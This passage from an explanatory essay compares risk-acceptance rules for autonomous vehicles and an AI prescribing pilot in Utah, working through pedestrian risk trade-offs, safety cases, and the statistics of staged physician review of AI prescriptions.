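The vehicles meet the positive risk balance criterion, with 20,000 fewer deaths overall. But they make passengers safer by doubling the danger to pedestrians, many of whom will never ride in one. Assessors could detect this problem with MEM, which limits the risk to an individual, if they applied it to pedestrians separately. Averaging the risk over the whole population would hide the problem.

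Koopman and Widen also object to leaving a known pattern of harm uncorrected. They cite a US investigation of a driver-assistance system involved in at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, which injured 15 people and killed one. The manufacturer eventually recalled the cars because of the pattern, although nobody had identified a single reproducible defect. US regulators have not usually considered whether a car is safer than average when deciding on such recalls.

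Other harms don't appear in crash statistics. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency work, often because a car had stopped to avoid a crash. Eleven happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district.

Koopman and Widen therefore propose to define risk as the probability of a loss, *or a pattern of losses*, combined with its importance to the people affected. Safety would mean meeting a set of constraints, which could include a positive risk balance and a limit on pedestrian deaths. Under such rules, a company could not offset extra deaths in one group with lives saved in another.

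Nolte and colleagues share many of these concerns but reply that existing definitions can accommodate them. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and protecting pedestrians can be one of those objectives. The narrower definition in technical standards also works if "harm" includes violations of values such as mobility or obedience to the law. They think the new term "loss" mostly shifts the difficulty to a new word.

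They are right that the old definitions are flexible enough. Koopman and Widen anticipated this argument, however, and answer that companies looking for the cheapest way to comply will choose the narrowest reading. Their point about incentives seems persuasive where the manufacturer interprets the standard itself. But a wider definition alone wouldn't settle the pedestrian case either, because somebody would still have to decide whether pedestrian deaths may rise at all, and by how much.

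Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, suggest making that decision explicit. Their safety case includes an ethical argument, in which developers explain the trade-offs between safety and values such as fairness and privacy, and show why the people affected or their representatives accept those trade-offs. This would at least give pedestrians a say. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. An official review after the loss of a British military aircraft in 2006 found that safety cases can become a paperwork exercise.

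### Acne prescriptions in Utah

The same rules can be tried on a medical case. On October 5, 2026, a state-approved pilot began in Utah that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Oversight loosens in stages. The last column shows what each stage could establish if the physicians found no errors:

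| Patients | What a physician does | Upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it | About 3% after 100 patients |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterward | About 0.6% after 500 patients |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

These limits come from the zero-failure bound and are not results of the pilot. They show that the first stage can establish little by itself. If the true error rate were just under 3%, the AI would issue about 12 wrong prescriptions to the next 400 patients, and the physician would find them only afterward.

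Whether a 0.6% error rate is acceptable depends first on how much harm the errors could cause. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so many errors would mean a few weeks of irritation or a cream that doesn't work. The list can't include isotretinoin pills, which treat severe acne but can cause serious birth defects. An error rate that is tolerable for creams would be alarming for those pills.

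A rare but serious error could still go unnoticed. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a different disease that looks like acne and needs prompt treatment. There is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients has this disease, so 500 correct prescriptions would be little evidence of how the AI handles such cases.

The acceptance rules would also require different evidence. For a GAMAB-style comparison, Utah would need the error rate of doctors who treat similar patients. If those doctors chose wrongly in 2% of cases, 500 reviews without an error would be enough to show that the AI is no worse. If they chose wrongly in 0.2%, Utah would need about 1,500 such reviews. For a positive risk balance, the state would also count patients who would otherwise have gone without treatment.

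Under ALARP, the cost of each review matters. If a review costs $10, finding one error costs about $1,700 at an error rate of 0.6% and $17,000 at 0.06%. Reviewing fewer prescriptions can therefore be reasonable as evidence of a low error rate accumulates, particularly when most errors are mild.

Conditions may change after the first 500 patients. The company might update the AI, or patients might learn which answers lead to the product they want. The weekly sample is meant to catch such changes, but may be slow to catch them. If the AI treats 1,000 patients a week and the error rate rises to 2%, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one of the week's 20 errors, and a sample of 20 has only a 33% chance. The state could base the sample size on how many wrong prescriptions it would tolerate before somebody noticed.

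These figures hold only if physicians recognize every error they review. If they missed half, 500 reviews without a detected error would support an error-rate limit no lower than 1.2%. A physician who sees only the information the AI had can't know what the patient forgot to mention, and may be inclined to agree with an AI that has been right many times before. Contacting a random sample of patients a month later could reveal such errors, but reviewing more prescriptions in the same way would not.
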